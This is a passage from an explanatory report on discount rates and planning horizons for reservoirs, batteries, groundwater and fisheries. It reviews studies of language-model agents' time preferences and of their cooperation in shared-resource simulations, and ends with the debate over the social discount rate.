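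WOFOSTGym lets designers base the reward on any part of the simulated state, so they could easily improve it by adding a price for nitrogen left in the soil at the end of the season. Choosing the price is harder, because it depends on how later crops would use the nitrogen.

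## What horizons do reservoir, hydropower and storage controllers use?

Water reaches a dam for free, so generating electricity from it always looks cheaper than burning fuel. Using the water now has a cost later if a dry season leaves too little in the reservoir to replace the most expensive power stations. An operator who plans only a few weeks ahead counts the fuel saved now but not the fuel needed later, so tends to empty the reservoir.

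Power companies and grid operators prevent this by putting a price on stored water. The *water value* is the expected future revenue, or fuel savings, from one more unit of water in the reservoir. The operator releases water only if it replaces electricity that costs more than the water value.

Suppose a reservoir is fairly full at the end of the wet season, and the operator could keep enough extra water to generate one megawatt-hour (MWh) in six months. In a drought (20% chance), that MWh would replace oil-fired power at $300. In an ordinary dry season (60%), it would replace gas-fired power at $60. If heavy rain makes the reservoir overflow (20%), the extra water earns nothing. The water value is 0.2 × 300 + 0.6 × 60 = $96, so a gas-fired plant that costs $70 per MWh should run today to save the water. An operator with a two-month horizon and no terminal value would price the water at zero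 and leave the plant off.

The result in this example depends on whether the planning horizon reaches the dry season. The discount rate hardly matters, because even at 12% a year the water value only falls from $96 to $91, which is still well above $70.

Water values can also be too high. *A Carryover Storage Valuation Framework for Medium-Term Cascaded Hydropower Planning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of each mistake. At Glen Canyon Dam in Arizona in the early 1980s, operators overvalued stored water and kept the reservoir very full. When unexpectedly large inflows arrived, they had to spill water, which badly eroded the spillways. At Shasta Dam in California in 2021, operators undervalued stored water and released too much, and the reservoir was critically low later that year.

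Chen and colleagues calculated water values for dams run by Portland General Electric, a power company in Oregon. They divided the planning horizon into a current period of some weeks and a future period. For each amount of water carried over, their model finds the most electricity the dams could generate in the future period, without discounting. An extra unit of water is worth little if the reservoirs are nearly full and a lot if forecasters expect low inflows.

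The length of the future period matters because the model assigns no value to water left at the end of it. If a full reservoir takes 20 weeks to run through the turbines and the future period is only 10 weeks, the model treats about half of the stored water as worthless.

### From years to hours

Brazil has around 160 hydroelectric and 130 thermal power stations under one national operator, and its reservoirs can hold water over from one year to the next. The operator has to plan for years of uncertain rain but also set the output of each station for tomorrow. Costa, Calixto and colleagues, in *Boundary Conditions for Hydrothermal Operation Planning Problems*, describe how it splits the job between three models:

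1. A five-year model with monthly steps, called NEWAVE, calculates a *future cost function* for every month. This gives the expected cost of running the system from then on, depending on how much energy the reservoirs hold and how wet conditions have been.
2. A two-month model, DECOMP, represents the dams in more detail and uses weekly steps in the first month. It takes NEWAVE's function for the end of the second month as its terminal value, and calculates its own function for the end of each week.
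3. A one-week model takes the weekly function as its terminal value. It uses hourly steps for the first day and daily steps after that, and the operator uses it to plan the next day.

The water value is the slope of the future cost function, or how much the expected cost falls with one more unit of stored water. The one-week model doesn't empty the reservoirs by the end of its seven-day planning horizon, because its terminal value includes the cost of later droughts. Any error in the five-year model also passes down to the daily schedule.

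A company can instead give its short-term schedulers a storage target, such as the carryover level in the Portland plan. A target is easier to follow but less flexible. If a power station breaks down and prices jump, a scheduler with a water value can compare it with the new price and decide whether to release water, while one with a fixed target has to keep the water in storage.

An RL agent that set releases every hour without such a terminal value would have a much harder task. To discount at 12% a year, it would need a gamma of about 0.999987, which gives an effective horizon of 77,000 steps.

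### How SDDP works

A large system has too many combinations of reservoir levels to calculate the future cost of each one. With only four reservoirs and 20 levels in each, a table would need 160,000 entries for every month. In 1991 Mario Pereira and Leontina Pinto published stochastic dual dynamic programming (SDDP), a method that avoids the table. Brazil has used it for over 25 years, according to *Capacity planning of renewable energy systems using stochastic dual dynamic programming* (Hole, Philpott and Dowson, 2023).

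SDDP starts with a rough guess of each month's future cost function, usually one that is much too low, and improves it by repeating two passes. Siddig, Song and Khademi (2021), in *Rolling Horizon Policies in Multistage Stochastic Programming*, set them out:

- **Forward pass.** The algorithm simulates the system from the first month to the last with randomly drawn inflows. Each month it picks the releases that minimise that month's cost plus the guessed future cost, and it records the reservoir levels.
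- **Backward pass.** The algorithm returns to those reservoir levels, starting from the last month. At each one it solves the month's problem for every possible inflow and averages the results. This gives an expected cost and a water value, which together define a straight line. The algorithm adds the line to the cost function that it uses for the month before.

For example, suppose that the average future cost is $500 million when the reservoirs hold 60 units, and that one more unit would save $4 million. The line through this point with that slope gives a cost of $580 million at 40 units. The true cost there is at least that high, because water becomes more valuable as it gets scarcer. At any reservoir level, the algorithm's estimate is the highest of all the lines so far, so it rises towards the true cost as the algorithm adds more.

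Unlike RL, SDDP needs a designer to supply the transition rule and the probabilities of the inflows. The straight lines also work only if each extra unit of water saves no more than the previous unit. Switching a turbine on or off can break this condition, which is one reason Chen and colleagues used a different method.

### The end-of-horizon effect

The backward pass has to start from some terminal value. If it is zero, the plan ends by emptying the reservoirs, which Costa and colleagues call the "end-of-world" effect. To avoid this, Brazil adds five years to the five-year plan, sets the terminal value to zero at the end of year ten, and ignores the results for the added years.

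Whether ten years is long enough depends partly on the discount rate. *Periodical Multistage Stochastic Programs* (Shapiro and Ding, 2019) uses a discount factor of 0.9906 per month for a version of the Brazilian problem, equivalent to the 12% a year used in the original planning project. This gives an effective horizon of about nine years. A cost at the end of year ten still has 32% of its full weight. If costs were the same every month for ever, 32% of their total discounted value would fall after year ten.

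The table repeats this calculation for two other discount factors that researchers have tried on such problems.

| Monthly discount factor | Yearly discount rate | Share of discounted costs after year ten | Plan length at which the share left out falls to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | about 1,360% | almost none | 21 months |
| 0.9906 | 12% | 32% | 41 years |
| 0.999 | 1.2% | 89% | 384 years |

A planner who lowers the discount rate to protect the future therefore also has to lengthen the plan or find a better terminal value. Lengthening the plan soon becomes impractical. Shapiro and Cheng (2020), in *Dual bounds for periodical stochastic programs*, tried to estimate the cost of an endless plan for a simple warehouse problem with a discount factor of 0.999. They needed to simulate at least 10,000 steps, which took more than 24 hours of computing. With 5,000 steps, the simulation left out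 so much of the cost that the result was unusable.

The shares in the table overstate the harm to today's decisions. Water saved this month affects costs after year ten only if the reservoirs are still fuller then because of it, and one very wet year that fills them would erase the difference.

The evidence on how much harm remains is mixed. Shapiro and Ding compared the ten-year plan with one that has no end. The ten-year plan used up almost all of the stored energy as its end approached, but the two plans had similar costs for about the first ten months. They note that operators usually apply only the first few months of a plan before making a new one, so the difference may not matter much in practice.

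Costa and colleagues, some of whom work for Brazil's grid operator, are more worried. In a simplified model with yearly steps, a plan with an end date gave lower water values in each of the first five years than a plan without one. The values were also nearly constant over those years, so steady values are not evidence that the end of the plan has stopped affecting them. A more detailed monthly model gave a similar result over 10,000 simulated inflow sequences. Without an end date, the system kept more water in its reservoirs, burned more fuel in wet seasons as a precaution, and had fewer power cuts.

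I think Costa and colleagues have the better evidence because they looked at the water values themselves. A small undervaluation might not show up in ten months of costs, but an operator who makes a new plan every month repeats it each time. Their models left out the growth of the power system, so we can't use them to estimate how much water Brazil has lost this way.

### Plans without a last month

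Infinite-horizon versions of SDDP rely on the seasons repeating. If demand, power stations and the probabilities of rain are the same every year, the future cost function for one January is the same as for the next. The algorithm can then join the end of December to the start of January and calculate 12 monthly functions instead of 120. The terminal value for each year comes from the years after it, so nobody has to choose one.

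This requires a discount factor below 1. Hole and colleagues, who used the method to plan new wind farms in New Zealand, treat the factor as the probability that the process continues for another step, using the equivalence described earlier.

Ju and Lan (2023), in *Dual dynamic programming for stochastic programs over an infinite horizon*, tested faster algorithms of this kind on a four-reservoir hydrothermal problem based on Shapiro and Ding's. They used discount factors of 0.8 and 0.9906 per period. Shapiro and Cheng, whom they cite for the choice, equate 0.9906 with 12% a year, so the period is a month. Unlike the Brazilian planning model, theirs treats every month alike, so it has no wet or dry season.

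With a discount factor of 0.9906, the new algorithms gave an upper bound on the lowest possible cost that was at most 39% above the lower bound. For a version of SDDP that also uses one cost function for all periods, the gap was 670%. The policies were about equally good, however. In 1,280 simulated months with new inflows, the policy from the main new algorithm cost 0.3% more than the one from SDDP. A third algorithm, designed for finite planning horizons, produced a policy that cost 19% more than the main new algorithm's. The main benefit of the new algorithms was therefore a better guarantee of how close a policy is to the best one. They also needed less computation per iteration.

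The discount factor of 0.8 is only useful for testing algorithms, as Shapiro and Ding acknowledge, because it gives an effective horizon of five months. They also tested a safety rule that forces thermal stations to run whenever stored energy falls below a set level. The rule made the system keep more water at 0.8 but made little difference at 0.9906, presumably because the plan at that higher factor already kept enough.

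Another option is a rolling horizon, as in the halibut study. Siddig and colleagues derived a limit on how much worse this can perform than the optimal plan for a given look-ahead, if the planner discounts. For problems without discounting, they suggest choosing the look-ahead based on the current state. This makes sense for a reservoir. If it is certain to overflow next month, saving water today can't affect anything after that, so a one-month look-ahead is enough.

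### Risk aversion in Brazil

Until 2013, Brazil's models minimised the average cost over many possible inflow sequences. *Avaliação do nível de aversão ao risco nos modelos computacionais* (CT PMO/PLD, 2026), a report by the technical committee for the models, explains that during long periods of low inflow, such a policy can let the reservoirs fall so far that the operator has to run expensive thermal stations the model did not call for.

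In March 2013 the government ordered CPAMP, the commission then in charge of the models' methods, to add risk aversion. The models now minimise

(1 − λ) × average cost + λ × average cost in the worst α of cases

The second average is the *conditional value at risk*, or CVaR. Brazil currently sets α to 15% and λ to 40%, so each of the worst cases counts 5.4 times as much as each of the others. In the reservoir example at the start of this section, the worst 15% of cases are all droughts, so the water value rises from $96 to 0.6 × 96 + 0.4 × 300 = $178 with the same horizon and discount rate.

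Since 2020 the models have also included minimum storage levels of 20% to 30% of capacity, depending on the region. NEWAVE usually checks storage at the end of the dry season in November and adds a penalty if it is below the minimum. The penalty is as high as the running cost of the most expensive thermal station.

To check the risk settings, CT PMO/PLD simulated 2026 with inflows at 60% or 80% of their long-term average, starting from either low or healthy reservoirs. It compared the thermal generation in each simulation with the amount required by a separate safety curve at each storage level. A λ of 35% was enough to meet the requirement in full, so the current 40% leaves some margin.

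The government's electricity monitoring committee decided in June 2026 to keep the same CVaR settings for 2027, according to the energy ministry's *CMSE define os parâmetros do nível de aversão ao risco*. It also asked for a timetable for several improvements, including considering a shorter horizon for the medium-term model. A shorter horizon could work if a better terminal value replaced the years removed, but with a terminal value of zero it would make the end-of-horizon effect worse.

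The discount rate has received less attention. CPAMP (2021) listed it among the topics left for later rounds of work.

### The shortages of 2001 and 2021

During Brazil's 2021 water shortage, the grid operator ran thermal stations that the official models had not scheduled, which cost consumers more than $3.8 billion. *How optimistic inflow forecasts distort dispatch, prices, and contracts* (Brigatto, Street and Dias Garcia, 2026) traces part of the problem to the inflow forecasts.

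Brazil's official forecasting method assumes that inflows will soon return to their long-term average, so it overestimates them during long droughts. It did so throughout the period from 2013 to 2021, when the country had several severe droughts. As a result, the models kept postponing the use of thermal stations, and the authorities repeatedly had to overrule them.

In the reservoir example, if forecasters lower the chance of a drought from 20% to 5%, and put an ordinary season at 70% and an overflow at 25%, the water value falls from $96 to $57. The $70 gas-fired power station then stays off, although the operator is as patient as before.

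Brigatto and colleagues proved that in a simplified system, an optimistic forecast can never raise the water value or reduce the current release. They then used SDDP to produce one policy from the biased forecasts and another from corrected ones, and tested both on the same corrected inflows. The policy based on biased forecasts led to lower reservoirs, later use of thermal stations, higher price peaks, a greater risk of shortages and higher expected costs. This is good evidence about the model. They say the historical record is consistent with the same mechanism but can't prove it, because nobody knows how the reservoirs would have fared with better forecasts.

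Risk aversion can partly make up for optimistic forecasts. With the current CVaR settings, the water value in the example would be $90 even with the wrong probabilities, so the gas station would run. But the models had included some risk aversion since 2013, and it evidently wasn't enough. Adjusting it to offset a forecasting error is also unreliable, because the right adjustment changes whenever the error does.

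The end-of-horizon effect would also have lowered water values, so we can't tell from low reservoirs alone which error was responsible. The evidence for the forecasting error is much stronger, because researchers could compare the forecasts with the inflows that followed. As with the northern cod, a lower discount rate would not have corrected the estimate.

The 2001 shortage was more severe, and the government had to ration electricity. A government commission chaired by Jerson Kelman, then head of the national water agency, concluded that the drought alone would not have caused rationing. It put much of the blame on power stations and transmission lines that were late or never built. A longer planning horizon can't replace a missing power station, and it might not even have saved more water, because a model that assumes new stations will open on time undervalues the water needed if they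 don't.

### Batteries and aquifers

Batteries need much shorter horizons than reservoirs because they can fill and empty within hours. Suppose a battery can buy power for $20 per MWh at 3 a.m. and sell it for $80 at 7 p.m. A controller with a horizon shorter than 16 hours can't take the evening price into account when it decides whether to charge. A two-day horizon also includes tomorrow's prices, but they don't change what the battery should do tonight because it will have emptied and refilled by then. Beyond about a day, a longer horizon adds little or no profit unless prices vary a lot from one day to the next.

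Even so, the default discount factor, γ = 0.99, can prevent this trade when time steps are short. With hourly steps, the $80 sale is discounted to $68 at 3 a.m., and the battery still charges. With five-minute steps, it is discounted to less than $12, so the controller would not buy power at $20.

The battery's lifespan is a slower resource. If the battery can survive only a certain number of charging cycles, using one today means having one fewer at the end of its life. Suppose that end is ten years away and the last cycle would earn $40 per MWh. At a discount rate of 12%, losing that cycle is worth about $13 per MWh today, so the owner should refuse any trade that earns less. A controller with a two-day horizon ignores this loss and will wear out the battery for a profit of $1 per MWh. The designer can fix this by adding a wear cost of $13 per MWh to the controller's calculations, which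 works in the same way as a water value.

The longer a resource stays in storage, the more the discount rate matters:

| Stored resource | Example of time until use | Weight at 1% a year | Weight at 12% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery charge | 16 hours | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| Water for the next dry season | 6 months | 99.5% | 94% |
| Water for a drought in later years | 5 years | 95% | 57% |
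| Groundwater | 50 years | 61% | 0.3% |

The discount rate alone can determine whether groundwater should be pumped now or saved. Suppose a cubic metre could earn a farmer 10 cents today or replace piped water costing $1 in fifty years. At 3% a year, the later use is worth 23 cents today, so the water should stay in the ground. At 5% it is worth less than 9 cents, and at 12% about a third of a cent. The two uses are worth the same at 4.7%. A better rainfall forecast would hardly change this, but for Brazil's reservoirs a better forecast can matter more than the discount rate.

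Very little RL research seems to address groundwater depletion, although that is where an agent's discount factor would matter most. The Kansas farm simulation described earlier was mainly about rivalry between neighbours. A useful experiment would give one agent control of a whole aquifer, train it at several discount rates, and measure how much water remains after a century.

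## What time preferences do language-model agents bring to a shared resource?

A controller built for one fishery has a discount factor, gamma, that anyone can look up and change. A general-purpose language model such as GPT or Claude has no such setting. Its developer may have used a gamma in training, as with AgriManager's farm model, but that gamma applies to the steps of a training exercise, not to years. If a fisheries department asks the model to recommend a quota, nobody has chosen the yearly discount rate behind the answer. The department has to state a rate in the prompt or measure the rate implied by the model's recommendations.

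### Choices between sooner and later money

Psychologists and economists measure people's patience by offering them a smaller sum soon or a larger one later, and the same method works on a language model. Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2026), in *EconEvals*, asked 16 models to choose for a user between $100 now and a larger sum after one month, six months, one year or five years. For the one-year delay, the larger sum ran from $101 to $120 in $1 steps. The researchers asked each question 20 times, reversing the order of the options half the time, and found the yearly interest rate that best fitted each model's choices. A model that chose $100 now over $106 in a year, but not over $107 in a year, would have a rate between 6% and 7%.

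The 16 models' discount rates ranged from 3.8% for GPT-5 mini to 11.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 14 were below 8%. Most models chose consistently. Giving the user one of 36 names made almost no difference in the six models tested this way. All 16 models came out between May 2024 and November 2025, so current models may differ.

These may be ordinary interest rates, which they resemble. A model advising someone about $100 has good reason to consider what the money could earn elsewhere, so its advice is weak evidence of how it would value a fish in thirty years. Fish and colleagues leave open whether the rates apply in other settings.

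If these rates did carry over, then under the marginal-growth rule GPT-5 mini's rate would leave about 12 tonnes of the slow stock from the earlier examples, and the rates of at least 11 of the other models would leave none. A software update could also change the target. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a rate of 5.4%, and its successor, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, had 11.3%. For a stock that can grow by 10% a year, that increase would lower the target from about 23 tonnes to zero, and a department that installed the new version might not notice that the rate had changed.

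Stating a rate in the prompt works much better, at least for money. Fish and colleagues told 15 of the models which interest rate the user wanted, from 1% to 20%, and offered sums just above and just below the break-even point. The models chose correctly 94% to 100% of the time. Setting a quota is harder because the model has to combine the rate with the stock's growth and the cost of fishing. A simple test would give a model the slow stock and several discount rates, then compare its quotas with the best quota for each rate.

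### Models with no usable discount rate

Vaguer instructions, such as telling a model to be future-oriented, change its patience less reliably. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) gave 12 models lists of choices, such as 19 cents now or 20 cents in four weeks, and asked at which question they would switch to waiting. Each model was told to be future-oriented, then separately to be present-oriented, and the study compared its average discount factors. Only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini, which both work through a problem before answering, came close to the largest possible difference of 0.33. GPT-4o became less patient when told to be future-oriented.

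Even a correct response to these prompts reveals little about how a model discounts over decades. If a model chooses 20 cents in four weeks over 19 cents now, we can infer only that its yearly discount rate is below about 95%.

Some models' choices don't fit any discount rate. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) varied both the delay and the extra payment for waiting. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, accepted a smaller extra payment for a longer delay, which is the reverse of discounting. The larger Qwen3-8B showed the normal pattern.

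Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, studied a later version of Qwen3-4B. Using a standard questionnaire for people, they found that language models discounted three to eight times less steeply than humans. The usual formula for scoring it gives a reward D days away a weight of 1/(1 + kD), with k about 0.013 for the human comparison group. By this formula, money a year away keeps 17% of its value for people and about 40% to 60% for the models. The models' yearly discount rates are therefore roughly 60% to 160%, far above those in *EconEvals*. The two studies used different models, so the different questions may not explain the whole gap, but a rate from one test is a poor guide to the rate from another.

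They also tested whether models respect a deadline. Each model chose between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years for someone who needed results within one to five years. Only the smaller sum would arrive in time, yet Qwen3-4B picked the larger one about half the time, and its choice depended mostly on the order of the options. Of the 30 models tested, only leading commercial ones, including GPT-5.4 and the Claude family, got 95% to 100% right. The smaller Claude models seemed to rely on a shortcut that failed at longer horizons.

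The small model failed even though it had information about time. Rios-Sialer and colleagues found that its internal signals formed ordered clusters for horizons from seconds to centuries. Adding a fixed pattern to those signals raised the odds of a long-term answer over a short-term one by a factor of about 3.4, but adding it more strongly degraded the text. The method can make a model more or less patient, but it can't yet set a specific discount rate, such as 3% a year.

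### Five agents and a lake

Money questions leave out the growth of the stock and the presence of rivals. Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, included both in a simulation called GovSim. Five agents, all running on the same language model, share a lake that can hold 100 tonnes of fish. Each month has three steps:

1. Every agent privately decides how much to catch, and the simulator carries out all five decisions at once.
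2. The simulator announces each agent's catch, and the agents discuss what to do.
3. The remaining fish double, up to the limit of 100 tonnes. If the stock falls below 5 tonnes, it collapses and fishing ends.

A run lasts up to 12 months. If the lake starts full, the agents can take 50 tonnes a month (10 tonnes each) indefinitely. Two more scenarios, about sheep on a pasture and factories on a river, use the same arithmetic.

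In 2024, the best model, GPT-4o, kept the resource going for 12 months in 53% of runs across the three scenarios. Nine of the 13 models in the main comparison did so in less than 10% of runs. These results are now mainly of historical interest. In *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) repeated the fishery scenario, the easiest of the three, with three runs per model. They also repeated a test in which the prompt warns that the stock will shrink next month if everyone takes more than a certain amount.

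| Model | 2024: runs lasting 12 months, all scenarios | 2025: average months, fishery | 2025: average months with the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% | 12 | 12 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 40% | 12 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Not tested | 12 | 12 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0% | 2 | 12 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0% | 1 | 12 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Not tested | 1 | 12 |
| Mistral-7B | 0% | 1 | 6.7 |

### Was it impatience?

Impatience is a poor explanation for these collapses. A tonne left in the lake becomes two tonnes a month later, so a sole owner would leave 50 tonnes unless the discount rate exceeded 100% a month. Rivalry lowers that threshold. Suppose four agents each take 10 tonnes a month, and the fifth can either do the same or take the remaining 60 tonnes at once and end the fishery. If there is no end date, taking all 60 is the better choice only at a discount rate above about 790% a year, which is far above any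 of the rates given earlier.

Bad arithmetic fits the evidence better than impatience does. The five GPT-4o-mini agents each took 20 tonnes in the first month, exactly one-fifth of the lake's stock. With a warning that stated the sustainable amount but gave no new reason to care about the future, they lasted the full year. GPT-4o took too little without the warning, only 59% of the possible catch, and 97% with it. This increase suggests that it had misjudged the limit, since greater patience would not have raised its catch.

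Piatti and colleagues also asked models to choose a catch without group discussion, and even the best model chose a sustainable amount at most 30% of the time. Models that did better on this test kept the resource going longer, but this may be because more capable models do better at both.

Coordination also matters, and the warning may have helped by giving all five agents the same number. In the first month, they have to fish before they can talk. When Piatti and colleagues removed the discussions, overuse rose by 22%. Curvo and colleagues tested mixed groups. One GPT-4o-mini agent among four DeepSeek-V3 agents overfished at first, then cut its catch after the others objected, and the stock survived. With two GPT-4o-mini agents, the stock survived in only one of three runs.

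The way a shared-resource problem is described can affect the outcome more than the choice of model. Curvo and colleagues replaced the fishing lake with a shared house where residents must clear rubbish as it piles up, but kept the underlying mathematics the same. Eight of 11 models lasted 12 months in every run, compared with three of the same 11 in the fishery. The agents often discussed taking turns, which they never did when fishing. A fixed discount rate can't explain why the same models behaved differently in the two settings.

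Trust between agents has a separate effect on how they manage a shared resource. Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, left the lake unchanged but told agents how much they liked, trusted or listened to one another. In groups of three, wholly positive relations gave clearly better results than wholly negative ones in 10 of 12 comparisons. Whether positive relations gave better results than telling agents nothing about their relations depended on the model. Someone who saw only the catches could easily mistake distrustful agents for impatient ones.

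### Groups that write their own laws

Newer models still have this problem. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, in a harsher version of the game where each agent needs seven tonnes a month to stay in. With a plentiful lake, 52.5% of groups lasted 12 months without anyone starving. That share rose to 75% when the agents could propose laws as short programs and vote on them. The improvement might be due to chance, since it is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the study's six comparisons.

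In another version, the lake's capacity shrinks to 65 tonnes, and the agents have to save fish early to get through the later months. This is a better test of foresight, and only 5% of groups passed, with or without laws. But the total supply exactly matched what five agents needed, so one small mistake could be fatal even to a patient group.

When the lake shrank further and could no longer feed everyone, the agents often proposed laws to expel a member but rarely passed them. Rehm then put one such law to repeated votes. It passed 8% of the time when it expelled a named agent at once, and 55% when it named no one and delayed the expulsion until a future crisis. The difference may reflect discounting, since the harm comes later in the second version, or just a reluctance to expel someone the agents can identify.

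### From twelve months to decades

GovSim doesn't test long-term patience because its fish recover too fast. A stock of 6 tonnes refills the lake after five months without fishing, whereas the slow stock in the earlier examples needs about sixty years to grow from 5 tonnes to 50. An agent could manage GovSim's lake perfectly by looking one or two months ahead.

Replacing the fish with a slow stock would also require a longer run, because a stock that grows by 5% a year would barely change in 12 months. A useful test would combine slow growth with yearly steps and run for at least a century. It could start with a single agent, to rule out distrust and poor coordination as causes of overfishing, and give that agent the growth curve and the sustainable catch, to reduce arithmetic errors. If the agent still overfished, impatience would be a much more likely explanation. Adding four more agents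 would then show how much damage rivalry does.

### When patience produces cooperation

Competition can lead even patient agents to overuse a shared resource. In *Caring for the future can turn tragedy into comedy*, Barfuss, Donges and colleagues (2020) studied a game in which selfish behaviour can push a shared environment into collapse. They combined game theory with simple reinforcement-learning agents and used no language models. The Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Collaboration in uncertain times can turn tragedy into comedy* (2020) explains that these agents learn in a way that resembles evolution. The study found that caring about the future can make cooperation worthwhile if the collapse is severe and distant enough. Under other conditions, everyone still has a reason to overuse the resource, even if they care strongly about the future.

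A simplified example shows why. Five fleets share a stock. Overfishing earns a fleet an extra 1 a year and adds 5 percentage points to the yearly risk of a permanent collapse. A healthy stock is worth L a year to a fleet that holds back, and a collapsed one is worth nothing. If the other fleets' overfishing already causes a yearly collapse risk of h, holding back pays when

0.05 γL / [1 − γ(1 − h)] > 1

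Here h is 0 if the other four hold back and 0.2 if they all overfish.

| Yearly value of a healthy stock (L) | Best choice at γ = 0.9 | Best choice at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Overfish | Overfish |
| 1 | Overfish | Hold back only if the others do |
| 5 | Hold back only if the others do | Hold back, whatever the others do |

In the middle row, raising γ to 0.99 makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. A fleet that expects the others to overfish also expects the stock to collapse soon, so it has few future catches to protect. At γ = 0.99, even the fleets in the top row would be better off if all five held back, but each gains by overfishing whatever the others do.

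Barfuss and colleagues also found that in large groups, the point at which cooperation becomes worthwhile depends on the damage per actor from collapse, not on how productive the shared resource is. They suggest this helps explain why disagreement about climate change can threaten international agreements. Disagreement about the damage from collapse could threaten cooperation in the fishery too. At γ = 0.99, a fleet that believes L is 5 will always hold back, while an equally patient fleet that believes L is 0.1 will always overfish.

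## What discount rate should a public resource be managed at?

The owners of a fishing fleet can choose whatever discount rate they like, but a government that manages a resource for everyone, including people not yet born, needs one it can defend in public. Economists have argued about this social discount rate for decades, mostly over dams, roads and climate change, and well-known proposals range from about 1% to 7% a year. Under the marginal-growth rule, a manager would keep about 40 tonnes of the slow stock at 1% and none at 7%.

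### The Ramsey rule

Much of the argument uses a formula based on Frank Ramsey's 1928 work. Suppose society gives up 1 unit of consumption this year and gets back 1 + δ next year. The social discount rate is the δ at which this exchange leaves society neither better nor worse off.

If people are richer next year, an extra pound does less for them. Economists usually assume that the wellbeing from an extra pound is proportional to c^(−η), where c is a person's consumption and η (eta) is a constant. With η = 1, an extra pound is worth half as much to someone twice as rich, and with η = 2 it is worth a quarter as much. So if consumption per person grows at a yearly rate g, next year's pound does (1 + g)^(−η) times as much good as this year's. Society may also count next year's wellbeing for less only because it is later, which means dividing it by 1 + ρ, where ρ (rho) is pure time preference.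 The exchange breaks even when

(1 + δ)(1 + g)^(−η) / (1 + ρ) = 1

For small rates, this is very close to

δ = ρ + ηg

Nicholas Stern, who led a review of climate change for the British government in 2006, used ρ = 0.1%, η = 1 and g = 1.3%, which gives a discount rate of 1.4%. William Nordhaus, whose climate model was the best-known alternative, used ρ = 1.5%, η = 2 and g ≈ 2%, which gives 5.5%. A benefit fifty years away keeps half of its weight at Stern's rate and 7% at Nordhaus's.

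Of the 4.1 percentage points between the two rates, 2.7 come from ηg, which lowers the weight on future people because they will probably be richer. Only 1.4 come from pure time preference, even though people often describe the dispute as being about whether future people matter less.

That assumption may be wrong for the people who depend on a particular resource. If a village lives by fishing and its income is falling by 1% a year, g is −1%. With Stern's other values, the village's discount rate is −0.9%, so the villagers should value next year's fish slightly more than this year's.

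### Should later wellbeing count for less?

Ramsey thought that discounting later enjoyments was "ethically indefensible". Hunger will hurt as much in 2080 as it does now, and a person's date of birth seems no better a reason for ignoring it than their place of birth. Stern agreed, and his 0.1% a year allows for the chance that humanity dies out, which comes to almost 10% over a century.

The economist Partha Dasgupta objected in 2007 that following Stern's values would require absurd sacrifices. In a simple economy where savings always earn 4%, a society that did so would save 97.5% of its income. Kenneth Arrow had earlier argued that morality doesn't require so much of anyone, and that each generation may give itself some priority.

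The 97.5% figure depends heavily on the model, though. Raising η to 2 halves it, because savers are then less willing to give up consumption for much richer descendants. Adding technical progress also lowers it. In a standard growth model where a third of income goes to the owners of capital, Stern's values imply saving about a third of income, which is high, but some countries save more. Dasgupta's objection therefore supports a higher η better than a higher ρ.

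The sacrifice is also limited in fisheries. Without harvest costs, even an owner with a discount rate of zero aims only for the stock that gives the maximum sustainable yield. The main hardship comes from rebuilding a depleted, slow-growing stock, which can mean decades without fishing.

### The argument from market returns

Nordhaus started from the observed return on investment. Suppose capital earns 5.5% a year, and fish left in the sea grow in value by 2% a year. If society catches $100 worth of fish and invests the money, its descendants will have about $1,450 after fifty years. If it leaves the fish, they will have about $270. A government that used a lower rate for fish would leave future people poorer, however much it cared about them. Nordhaus therefore chose ρ and η together so that the Ramsey rule matched observed returns.

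Nordhaus also tested Stern's values on an imaginary problem that would cost the world 0.1% of its consumption every year forever, starting in 2200. With Stern's values, people today should give up as much as 56% of a year's consumption to prevent it. With his own values, the figure is about 0.003%. Many people will find the first answer too high, but the second is also hard to defend because it gives almost no weight to a permanent loss.

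The best reply to Nordhaus is that his argument works only if somebody keeps the money invested. If the present generation sells the fish and spends the proceeds, its descendants get neither the fish nor the 1,450. Even a well-run fund can't bring back an extinct whale species. Stern added that market rates can't reflect the interests of unborn people, because they don't trade in today's markets. A government should take Nordhaus's argument seriously if it has a real fund and money can replace the resource, but few fisheries meet both conditions.

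The market approach also depends on which return is used. Nordhaus's 5.5% is what investors earn on risky capital, and safe investments earn much less. *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), an independent study that the UK Treasury commissioned, reports that inflation-linked British government bonds were yielding about 2% above inflation in June 2026. Its version of the Ramsey rule gives 1.875%. For safe benefits, the ethical and market approaches now lead to nearly the same rate, at least in Britain.

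In earlier years, bond yields were far below the Treasury's rate. Freeman and Groom attribute this partly to central banks buying bonds. A quota controller that took its discount rate from the bond market would have raised its target stock when those purchases pushed yields down and lowered it when the purchases ended, even though nothing about the fish had changed.

### What experts recommend

In 2018 Moritz Drupp, Mark Freeman, Ben Groom and Frikk Nesje published a survey of more than 200 experts on discounting, nearly all economists. The experts' recommended long-term rates for safe projects ranged from 0% to 10%, with a median of 2%. More than three-quarters of the experts found 2% acceptable, so they disagreed much less in practice than the range suggests.

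The most common answer for pure time preference was zero, the median was 0.5%, and a few high answers raised the average to 1.1%. Most of the experts didn't follow the simple Ramsey rule. With the average answers for ρ, η and growth (1.1%, 1.35 and 1.7%), the formula gives 3.4%, but the average recommended rate was about 2.3%. Many respondents evidently considered other factors, such as uncertainty about growth.

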